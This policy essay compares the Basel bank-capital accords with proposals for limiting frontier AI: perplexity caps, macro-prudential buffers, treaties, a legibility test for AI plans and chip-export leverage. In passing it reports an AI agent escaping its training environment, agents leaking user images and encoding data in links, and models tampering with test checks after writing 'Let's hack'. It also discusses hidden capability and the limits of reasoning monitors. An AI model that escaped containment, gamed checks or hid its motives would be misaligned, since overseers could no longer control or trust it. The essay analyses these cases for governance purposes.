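If neither country ever applies the rule, both get 0, so North gains by going first if *T*/*H* is less than *s*/*b*, or 60%. Over ten years, North should be willing to lead if it expects South to follow in less than six. If South follows after two years, North gets 20 and South gets 34, because South spends two years taking North's business and eight sharing the benefits of the common rule. Each country would therefore rather move second, even when leading is better than a permanent stalemate.

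South also needs a reason to join, since it gets 5 a year from waiting and 3 from joining. Without a threat to its market access or some concern for its reputation, it never joins and North loses 2 every year.

Europe's conditional law could in principle solve this. By refusing to go first, Europe denies the United States the business it would gain from European strictness, so the United States gets 3 with a common rule and 0 without one. That should push it to adopt the rule, but only if American officials think the rule is worth having. Several of them plainly thought the burdens of some parts outweighed the benefits. If the United States puts little value on the trading rules, European delay doesn't hurt it, and Europe has also given up the protection those rules would provide.

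The way Europe divided the package suggests that the fear of losing business is at least partly real, and not just an excuse for governments that wanted softer rules anyway. The Commission explains that banks in wholesale markets can easily sell financial products across borders. If French banks need a little more capital, a small firm in Lyon is unlikely to move its loan to New York, but a large investor can buy a derivative from an American bank the same day. So *b* is small for most lending and large for trading, and Europe applied the lending rules in 2025 without waiting for other countries. States that agreed on a legibility rule for AI could stall in the same way, especially over systems whose customers can easily switch to a foreign supplier.

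Britain fits this explanation less well because it also delayed the lending rules. According to the Commission, Canada and Japan had applied the trading rules by mid-2024 and the United States had not, so some countries went ahead without waiting for it. Canadian and Japanese banks may compete less directly with the large American trading houses, or the two governments may have put more weight on keeping their promise to adopt the rules.

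Waiting also causes problems that the table leaves out. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the March proposal set no deadline, which makes it hard for risk managers to get money for the work. The proposal also left the Europeans and the British without the date they were waiting for. At a June conference panel summarised by Eurofi (2026), a financial policy forum, participants warned that differences between national rules make cross-border risks harder to assess and encourage firms to move business to less regulated markets.

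### What had changed since 1988

The American agencies had also held back for others in 1987, when they refused to finalize their joint proposal with Britain without Japan. But the terms were still being negotiated then, and the talks produced a text with a deadline at the end of 1992. In the 2020s everyone had already agreed to the terms, so each delay gave governments another chance to revise them at home.

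The biggest difference is probably the position of the United States. In 1987 it wanted the rule and controlled a market that the reluctant country's banks could not do without. By 2024 it was the reluctant country, and its market was still the one that other countries' banks needed most. European and British regulators could have made it harder for American banks to operate in London or Frankfurt. Barr alluded to this when he said that adopting the standards would ensure that foreign regulators considered the rules on American banks strong enough. Neither the European nor the British announcements contain such a threat. The Bank of England, which had gone first with the Americans in 1987, waited to see what they would do.

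Memories of the financial crisis had also faded. In the 1980s, Congress had acted on bank capital about a year after the Latin American debt crisis began. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, opened the March 2026 meeting by noting that almost two decades had passed since the financial crisis and that some of the rules might need recalibrating. But fading memories can't be the whole explanation, because several American regional banks failed in the spring of 2023, months before the first proposal, and that proposal still collapsed.

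Banks made much the same complaint about foreign rivals when they lobbied in the 1980s and the 2020s. In 1987 the American agencies responded by bringing in Japan. In the 2020s governments responded by softening their own rules, which was easier than making foreign governments tighten theirs. American banks needed this argument less because the proposal was already changing in their favor. On the last day for comments, five trade groups asked for further reductions in capital charges, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Groups Push to Reduce Basel Proposal Capital Charges* (2026).

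The Basel Committee's growth from 12 countries to 28 jurisdictions seems to matter less than one might expect. All of its members agreed to the rules in 2017, although a larger group should find it harder to agree. By March 2026 about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding standards or were about to, according to the Basel Committee (2026). The delays and softening came from a few of the largest financial centres, which would also have been part of a committee of 12.

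### The case for the changes

Despite the delays and softening, most of Basel III is in force. The definition of capital, the higher minimums, the buffers and the leverage ratio do not depend on the rules still in dispute. Aiken and colleagues report that large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis, adding more than $1 trillion. By comparison, staff told the March meeting that all the recent changes together, including the looser leverage ratio, would lower required core capital across the American banking system by about $117 billion, a little under 6% of what banks have.

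Staff also said that requirements would probably remain at least as strict as before the pandemic, and well within the range identified as best in academic studies. They expected the chance of bank failures and crises to rise by an "immaterial amount". That estimate depends on their models, but nobody at the meeting offered a competing one.

Some of the changes correct real faults. A bank may have to hold capital twice for the same trading loss, once under the Basel rules and again under the stress test. The surcharge formula has a different fault, because it scores banks partly by their size in dollars, which grows with prices and the economy. If a bank and the economy both double in dollar terms, the bank is no more important than before, but its surcharge can still rise. Christopher Waller, another governor, pointed out that Bank of America was the largest bank in the world in 1930 with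 $6 billion of assets, about the size of a community bank today. Lisa Cook agreed that the formula needed fixing but doubted the proposed change. She wanted to measure banks against the financial system itself, because an adjustment based on national income could become inaccurate again within ten years.

The surcharge proposal is harder to defend on short-term borrowing from other financial firms, which can disappear overnight in a panic. The Federal Reserve had meant this funding to account for about 20% of a bank's score. It turned out to account for about 30%, and the proposal would bring it back to 20%. Barr replied that if banks relied on such funding more than expected, the danger was also larger than expected, which was no reason to give it less weight. Staff answered that this funding had stayed at about 20% of the largest banks' total assets. Barr's figures showed a rise from 30%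 to 40% of risk-weighted assets, which staff attributed partly to banks buying safer assets after the pandemic. The staff's measure is the better guide to whether banks had changed their behaviour, but it does not settle Barr's point about the original estimate, since a formula restored to its intended weights can still understate the risk.

The softened trading rules are the hardest to defend. In the United States, the cap on what a bank's model can add to its capital requirement means the model counts only when it gives a low number. Fixing double counting does not require such a cap, and nothing about the American economy explains it. In Europe, the multiplier protects banks from any increase in required capital, even when the increase reflects a real risk. The stated reason is competition. If the multiplier ends on schedule, the trading rules will take full effect there in 2030, eight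 years later than the Basel Committee's members first agreed.

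## AI proposals that resemble or borrow from bank capital rules

In November 2026 OpenAI asked rival AI developers to accept a common limit, for much the same reason that American regulators had once wanted Japanese banks under the same rule as American banks. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more able than humans) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they thought the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

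OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment it was training in. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They said labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, which is the same problem that countries face in the regulator's dilemma.

They also gave a reason to limit even an AI system that wanted exactly what its makers wanted. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A legibility rule addresses the same worry, but it restricts which plans a lab may act on, while OpenAI's proposal restricts how capable the system may become.

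### What perplexity measures

The measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

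If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next in a test text, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

Suppose the text has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39, and the perplexity is *e* to that power, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which they call pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

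A limit based on perplexity would set a minimum loss, because loss falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Each lab would promise not to train a model below that minimum until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, and he published OpenAI's own figures even though they would help competitors.

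*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A limit set 0.1 below the current loss would have affected nobody for four and a half years at the old rate, but OpenAI would reach it in under eight months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the faster fall may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small test sample.

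### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and explained why he would not base a limit on loss alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, but loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table lists four OpenAI models from his comparison, with Anthropic's own capability score for each, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

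| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit agreed in 2023 could have failed to restrict most of the progress made in those years.

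It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress now. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. On that estimate, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs, and labs under a limit would presumably put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

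Kaplan also thinks labs could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. He argues that a lab could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

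A lab could also get around a limit on loss in a less obvious way, by changing its model very little. Suppose labs agree not to go below a loss of 0.85, and one lab's model is at 0.80. If the lab makes the model give the correct word 150 times less probability in one case out of a hundred, the average loss rises by 0.05 and the model appears to comply, though it predicts the other 99 words as well as before. A lab near the limit would have a reason to report less ability, much as banks reported less risk to get a lower capital requirement.

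Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the lab had hidden. Some cases would stay ambiguous, because a lab might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several words at once or to split text into pieces differently. Supervisors had the same trouble with banks' models, where several choices could be defensible.

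Kaplan's remaining objection is that labs would shift the effort they saved on pretraining to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Critics of the leverage ratio similarly argue that banks under a crude limit will move into riskier assets. The evidence that banks do this is mixed, but labs have already shown that they can gain a great deal from reinforcement learning while loss hardly changes.

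*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites a point from Anthropic's reply, that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused discoveries would pile up, and that someone could steal them or a lab could break the rule and catch up very quickly. In the two-country table, the business *b* that moves to the lax side stayed the same every year, but here it would grow the longer the limit lasted. If safety is worth 3 and exclusion from a market is a loss of 4, an outsider joins when *b* is 5 but stays out once *b* reaches 8. A limit on pretraining could therefore become harder to keep the longer labs complied with it.

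Kaplan's objections are a strong case against using loss alone, but a weaker one against using it at all. Larsen and colleagues share most of his concerns and still favour the limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and labs could improve the standard later. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is once training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Banking regulators, too, eventually combined a crude measure with more detailed ones, after each kind had failed alone.

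Labs would still have to agree on how to measure loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set, much as the Basel Committee gave banks identical hypothetical portfolios. Labs may find it harder to agree on whether to limit loss or overall capability. A lab strong in pretraining would reach a loss limit early, while one strong in reinforcement learning would prefer a loss limit to a capability limit. In 1987 each delegation to the Basel Committee had a similar reason to defend its own definition of capital.

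Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. Altman has linked the idea to the White House Accords, in which labs agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. The accords give the labs a forum, but Britain and the United States were more specific in January 1987, when they published a formula, proposed risk weights and said which banks the rule would cover.

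### Safety buffers modelled on Basel III

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) borrows much more from bank regulation. Macro-prudential rules deal with risks that build up across a whole financial system, which a supervisor looking at one bank at a time can miss. Mehta applies them to AI models that labs use internally, in research and production, because most product rules apply only once a lab releases a model.

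| In banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI | What already resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers based on risk | More testing and audits for riskier uses | Nothing close |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important labs | The EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Buffers that grow during credit booms | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge | Nothing |
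| Public disclosure | Published computing use, safety tests and incident counts | EU documentation rules and voluntary company reports, in part |
| Plans for closing a failing bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Promises to pause in some early company policies |
| Technical experts at central banks | A government unit with machine-learning experts | Units in Britain, the United States and the EU |

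The promises to pause have already weakened. Mehta notes that Anthropic replaced its promise with safety roadmaps and risk reports when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

Three numbers would determine how strict the controls on a model are. One of them, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the amount of computation used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, or how many users and other systems it can affect. Both are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. Another variable is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who are not independent or who have limited access. The last is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

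Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent, Model X, with invented thresholds.

| | Model X | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk, best estimate | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute-at-risk, cautious estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Same |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The best estimate is 3 × 10²⁶ operations multiplied by an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. But the lab has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the true values could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The supervisor uses those higher values, which put the model in the strictest tier. A lab that withholds information therefore faces tighter controls, whereas banks that used internal models benefited when supervisors couldn't see the alternatives the banks had rejected.

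Model X misses the other two thresholds as well. Its lab would have to isolate it further from the network, stop it from changing software that other systems use until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. Outside evaluators would then test it before the lab could move it to a lower tier.

The testing requirement may be easier to satisfy than it looks. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, which a fully independent team with complete access could supply in the same number of actual hours. An hour of testing by the lab's own staff counts for only 0.3 of a weighted hour, but another 1,373 hours of their work would also close the gap, without giving any outsider access. Mehta wants to discount repeated tests of the same weaknesses, which would help only if someone could identify the repeats.

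A more serious problem with the autonomy score is that a riskier competitor would lower the requirements for everyone else. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's scores halve although Model X has not changed, and its cautious estimate falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier. The controls that tighten during capability surges might offset this, but only if they tighten at least as much.

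Mehta expects labs to manipulate their figures and borrows remedies from Basel. Any trained evaluator would assign the autonomy and reach scores from a standard table, and the result would serve as an output floor. Labs would publish both their own figure and the standard one, and auditors could penalise serious misreporting. These remedies are well suited to the problems documented with banks' internal models, but regulators took decades to develop them, and the American proposal of March 2026 leaves out the output floor.

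Mehta proposes that labs in the United States send their reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the reports. Neither body has the legal power to demand them or enforce the rules, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. A bank's balance sheet has to add up, but nothing similar constrains a figure for AI capability. Lenders continually reprice a bank's risk, while no market does this for a lab's. AI capabilities can change within weeks, and nothing comparable to a central bank's emergency lending can stop a misaligned system from spreading. Mehta accepts that the ratios might give false assurance, and hopes to test this through exercises in which one team attacks and another responds.

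### Making AI labs hold capital

A former bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed a more literal version, in which a lab would hold capital in proportion to the risk that its models do something their makers did not intend. Independent safety researchers would measure the risk or check the measurements. In the proposal's illustrative figures, a lab would hold 1 to 3% of the revenue from a narrow system whose outputs can mostly be checked by formal proof, 5 to 10% for a general model that has passed outside tests, and 20 to 35% or more for a powerful system whose reasoning nobody can verify.

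This scheme would charge labs for opacity instead of forbidding it. If a lab with $10 billion of revenue moved from a 7.5% requirement to 27.5%, it would have to set aside another $2 billion. If investors want a 10% return on that money and it earns 4% in government bonds, the lab loses $120 million a year, or 1.2% of revenue. A lab that expected an opaque model to raise its revenue by more than that, after costs, would pay and go ahead.

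The proposal treats capital as money held in reserve, an error Admati has repeatedly corrected. A bank capital rule limits borrowing, so a lab that had raised its money from shareholders might satisfy one without changing anything. If the lab instead had to keep the money idle, the rule would be more like a deposit against future damage. That could be useful for harms that money can repair, but in a catastrophe the deposit would be too small and there might be nobody left to compensate.

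Its author concedes that the most important risks from misaligned AI are not financial, that the measurements must be hard to game, and that formal proof of some outputs does not show that a system is safe. The scheme relies on investors to penalise risky labs by marking down the shares of those that have to set aside more. It specifies no sanction for a lab that fails to set aside enough. The author expects the scheme to make the race between labs more cautious but not to stop it.

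### A standard built by consensus

*Scaling and Sustaining Standards* (2023) is a case study of the Basel accords meant to inform standards for AI and biosecurity. It is about process and does not propose a measure or a penalty. It attributes the accords' success above all to years of consultation, personal relationships and a permanent secretariat, in a field where everyone agreed what a banking crisis was and wanted to avoid one. Its conclusions for AI are fairly discouraging. An international standard would need much more groundwork, would be less likely to succeed without many early warnings short of catastrophe, and would come too slowly for anyone to count on it to delay AI development.

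The case study's emphasis on consensus seems right about the accord's content but too strong about how the accord came about. The Committee's work had not produced a common minimum capital standard before Britain and the United States made their own deal outside it. The case study also gives some credit to American power and market pressure on banks, which probably explain more of the timing than consensus does.

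More than 100 jurisdictions have reportedly adopted the accords to some degree, but that figure doesn't measure how strict their rules are. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* finds that most countries outside the Basel Committee have implemented Basel II and III shallowly and very selectively, largely because the standards are so complex. An AI standard as complex as Mehta's could spread the same way, with many governments adopting only the easy parts.

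### Treaties and the rival that stays out

Plans for AI treaties share a basic design in which extra duties apply above a threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and find that most base the threshold on the computation used in training. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a few add another above which nobody could.

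Computation is easier for outsiders to monitor than perplexity because it requires physical chips from a small number of suppliers. But better algorithms let a lab train an equally capable model with less computation, so the threshold has to be updated repeatedly. Some researchers propose reviewing it once a year, others every couple of months. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, but outsiders would have to rely on the lab's own measurement or gain access to its models.

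Both measures also depend on where progress comes from. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. He cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but a year later OpenAI's loss began falling much faster. A threshold based on either source of progress would have missed one of these shifts.

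Many of the proposals let a lab continue only if its model passes tests for dangerous abilities. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable and complete, and that small changes in a question's wording can alter the results. Righetti, whom they cite, argues that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would therefore require developers to prove that their models are safe, rather than leaving governments to prove that the models are dangerous.

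Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering AI development above a threshold of computation. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance. The institutes could halt development if they found the risks unacceptable, whereas the Basel Committee's reviewers can only publish a bad grade.

The treaty proposal gives competition between states as one reason for a treaty, because competition could lead each government to neglect safety. Competition also gives a government a reason to stay out while others sign. The proposal doesn't overlook this problem, since it lists incentives among the processes an agreement needs. OpenAI's proposal comes closer to assuming that rivals will join. Altman and Brockman called their pledge one that "every frontier lab should be willing to make", but a lab that is behind may have the most to gain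 from refusing. Mehta's scheme assumes that the major labs will comply and leaves the problem of labs that won't to later work. The proposal for capital requirements includes no way to stop a lab from moving to a country without them.

The 1988 negotiators could not make that assumption about Japan, but they could bargain with access to the New York and London markets. Mehta's proposal comes closest to using such leverage. Under it, the United States, the EU and a third large jurisdiction would adopt a common baseline, recognise one another's approvals, and use export controls against countries that stay out. Whether this would bring in a reluctant state depends on how much it needs their chips and customers, and on whether they would actually withhold them. In 1987 the governments with the important markets wanted the rule themselves. Mehta acknowledges the objection that the American agency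 in the plan is currently disinclined to enforce such a rule.

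## Could rivals adopt a shared limit on opaque AI plans?

A legibility rule would let AI systems act only on plans that competent humans can understand. Before rivals could agree on such a rule, they would have to decide who counts as competent, how long those people get to review a plan, and how they prove they understand it. A power grid is a useful hypothetical example because a bad plan could leave millions of people without electricity, and engineers already know how to test such plans.

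### A plan to reorganise a power grid

An AI system proposes to reorganise an electricity grid that serves 10 million people. The plan changes which lines carry power at which hours, moves several large batteries and resets automatic switches at 400 substations. The plan saves $300 million a year in the developer's simulations, but nobody at the grid company can see why it works.

Under the rule, the energy regulator picks five engineers who could run such a grid themselves and have no ties to the developer or the grid company. If every citizen had to be able to follow the plan, the rule would ban most ordinary engineering, and if one brilliant employee of the developer were enough, it would ban almost nothing. The engineers get a written explanation and ten working days to understand the plan. A plan for restoring power after a storm could not wait that long, so it would have to be simpler.

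The engineers then take a test in two parts. An examiner first describes 20 situations, such as the failure of a main line on the hottest day of the year, and the engineers predict what the reorganised grid would do. At least 16 predictions have to match an independent simulation. Next, the examiner divides the plan into 20 sections and secretly puts a serious flaw into ten of them. The engineers have to reject at least nine of the flawed sections and accept at least eight of the sound ones. They would fail this second part if they rejected every section, and would pass it only about once in 1,700 attempts if they tossed a coin for each.

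The second part draws on research into checkable AI answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call a system's answers checkable if a checker accepts the correct ones and rejects every wrong one, however persuasive.

If the panel fails the test, the company can't use the plan, but the developer can submit a simpler one. If the best plan that passes saves $240 million, the rule costs $60 million a year, and factories on this grid pay slightly more for power than competitors in a country without the rule.

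The test shows whether the engineers understand the plan, but not why the AI system proposed it. Suppose the plan also guarantees the power supply of the developer's data centres. The engineers could follow every step and predict every effect without knowing whether the system proposed the plan for that reason. To find out, someone would have to read the system's reasoning.

### Whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning

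Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), about 40 researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, set out why this text is informative and why it might not stay so. The paper explains that nearly all leading models pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word. A model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point.

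A grid plan needs many such steps, so some of the reasoning behind it should appear in the text. In tests, models often wrote phrases like "Let's hack" before they cheated. But the text may not contain all of the reasoning, and on easier tasks a model can leave out the part that matters. Korbak and colleagues also list several ways developers could lose this partial view of a model's reasoning. Heavier training on right answers alone might make the text drift from readable English. Rewarding the text for looking good might make it a less reliable guide to what drives the model. New model designs might reason internally without words.

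Researchers have since measured some of this. In one kind of test, they change a model's input, see whether its behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can tell from the written reasoning what caused the change. In another, they give the model a task whose result reveals how the model did it. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the model's program still passes the checks, the model must have tampered with the checks, and the monitor should find this in the written reasoning.

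*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied such tests to a model that writes a block of text at once instead of one word at a time. The model was about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model from the same family. This is mildly reassuring about new designs, but the tests made the model write many blocks in sequence, so much of its reasoning still had to pass through text. The researchers also suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text does not show.

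A developer could also report a rising monitorability score even though the model's written reasoning had no more influence on its answers than before. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on problems with checkable answers made models easier to monitor only with some training data. Where monitoring did get easier, the models attended more to the question but did not depend more on the reasoning they had written.

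This evidence supports using written reasoning as a warning system, but it does not yet justify treating reasoning without warning signs as proof of a plan's purpose. Korbak and colleagues say much the same. For the grid, the main check would have to be the engineers' test of the plan itself.

### What legible answers cost

Requiring checkable answers can make a model less accurate. Kim and Lee describe an experiment from 2024 in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school maths problems in a form that a weaker model could check. It got 60% of them right, while a model trained only to be correct got 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax.

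Kim and Lee ran a similar experiment and then tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the finished solution so that a checker can verify it.

| Model | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
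| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

The translator almost eliminated the tax. This is encouraging but preliminary, since the models were small and old, the problems were easy, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. They suspect that the tax was so large partly because the single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Their translator counts as faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, even by a different route. It might therefore produce an explanation of the grid plan that engineers can check, but that explanation would not show why the solver chose the plan.

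Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave a much weaker model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether it could then solve the problem. More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to weaker models. The correlation was −0.39, which suggests a mild trade-off.

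The overall ranking of the 12 models suggests an even milder one. The most accurate model came 11th for usefulness, but the third and fourth most accurate came first and third, and the correlation between the two rankings is only about −0.17. Much of the most useful reasoning was long and repetitive, so it would take more of the engineers' ten days. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading closed models because their developers show outsiders only summaries of the reasoning. The size of the tax is therefore least certain for the systems where a legibility rule would matter most.

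Whether rivals need an accord depends on the size of the penalty for keeping AI plans legible. If translators kept it so small that each country valued the added safety more than the business it lost to other countries, each would adopt the rule on its own. If the penalty is closer to the gap between 57% and 22%, a reluctant rival will need strong pressure to adopt the rule.

### Whether the conditions of 1988 hold

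A legibility rule applies to organisations that act on AI plans, and there are far more of these than there are companies that train the models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that five to ten companies can train the most capable AI systems, fewer than the twelve countries that made the Basel accord. Judged by that number alone, AI looks at least as easy to regulate as banking was. But once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone with enough computers can run it without the developer's involvement.

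AI has had warnings, but nothing comparable to the debt crisis of 1982. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) ran beside a headline about OpenAI agents that had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and reportedly created nearly a million links carrying encoded information. OpenAI's pause that September, and its later call for shared limits, show that such incidents can lead a company to act. Governments have had less reason to act, because no AI developer has yet needed the kind of rescue that led Congress to demand more bank capital. The September incident was also about containing an AI system, which is a different problem from acting on a plan that nobody understands.

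Researchers have no common measure of legibility, though this gap is probably temporary. Roytburg and colleagues found that some researchers define legibility by whether weaker AI models can catch bad answers, others by whether people can read the text, and others by an AI judge's opinion. Korbak and colleagues add that nobody knows how much legibility is enough for safety in a given field. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a candidate measure that is easy to run. A capable AI model follows standard instructions to score the text on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. However, an AI judge may follow text that a person can't.

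A minimum legibility score for AI plans could work as a common standard even if it were as arbitrary as the 8% capital requirement for banks. The 2025 paper resembles the Basel Committee's early groundwork, since researchers from rival companies and a British government institute agreed on what to measure next. However, the paper lists no Chinese institution among its affiliations, and an accord without China would leave out a major competitor, as a bank accord without Japan would have in 1987.

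Regulators with authority are harder to find for AI. The American banking agencies had statutory authority, but no American agency can order a developer to prove that its AI's plans are legible. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, though the ban never became law. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

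Regulators of particular industries could fill part of this gap. An energy regulator that can already refuse an unsafe change to the grid might require a legibility test without waiting for a general AI law. But much of what AI systems do has no such regulator, whereas nearly every major bank had a supervisor in 1988.

### Chips in place of market access

Japanese banks in 1987 feared losing access to the New York and London markets. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is losing access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of leading AI systems, and that countries without a certificate be barred from importing the best chips. Within a country, a company that refused oversight would be unable to accumulate enough chips to train a leading model.

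The chip supply chain makes withholding chips more plausible. Belfield notes that many steps in it have only one to three companies worldwide, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He adds that withholding chips would matter less if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge concentrations of them.

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, but for a different purpose. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted China's use of chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's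 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls, a purpose unrelated to how carefully Chinese developers oversee their models.

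Japanese banks had New York branches that they could lose, but the United States can't threaten to withhold chips from China that it already withholds. It could offer them as a reward instead. In the two-country table, a reward worth more than 2 would bring in the outsider, just as a penalty worth more than 2 would. But the chips would give China the computing power that American policy is meant to deny it, so an American government would have to value the legibility rule more than its lead in chips.

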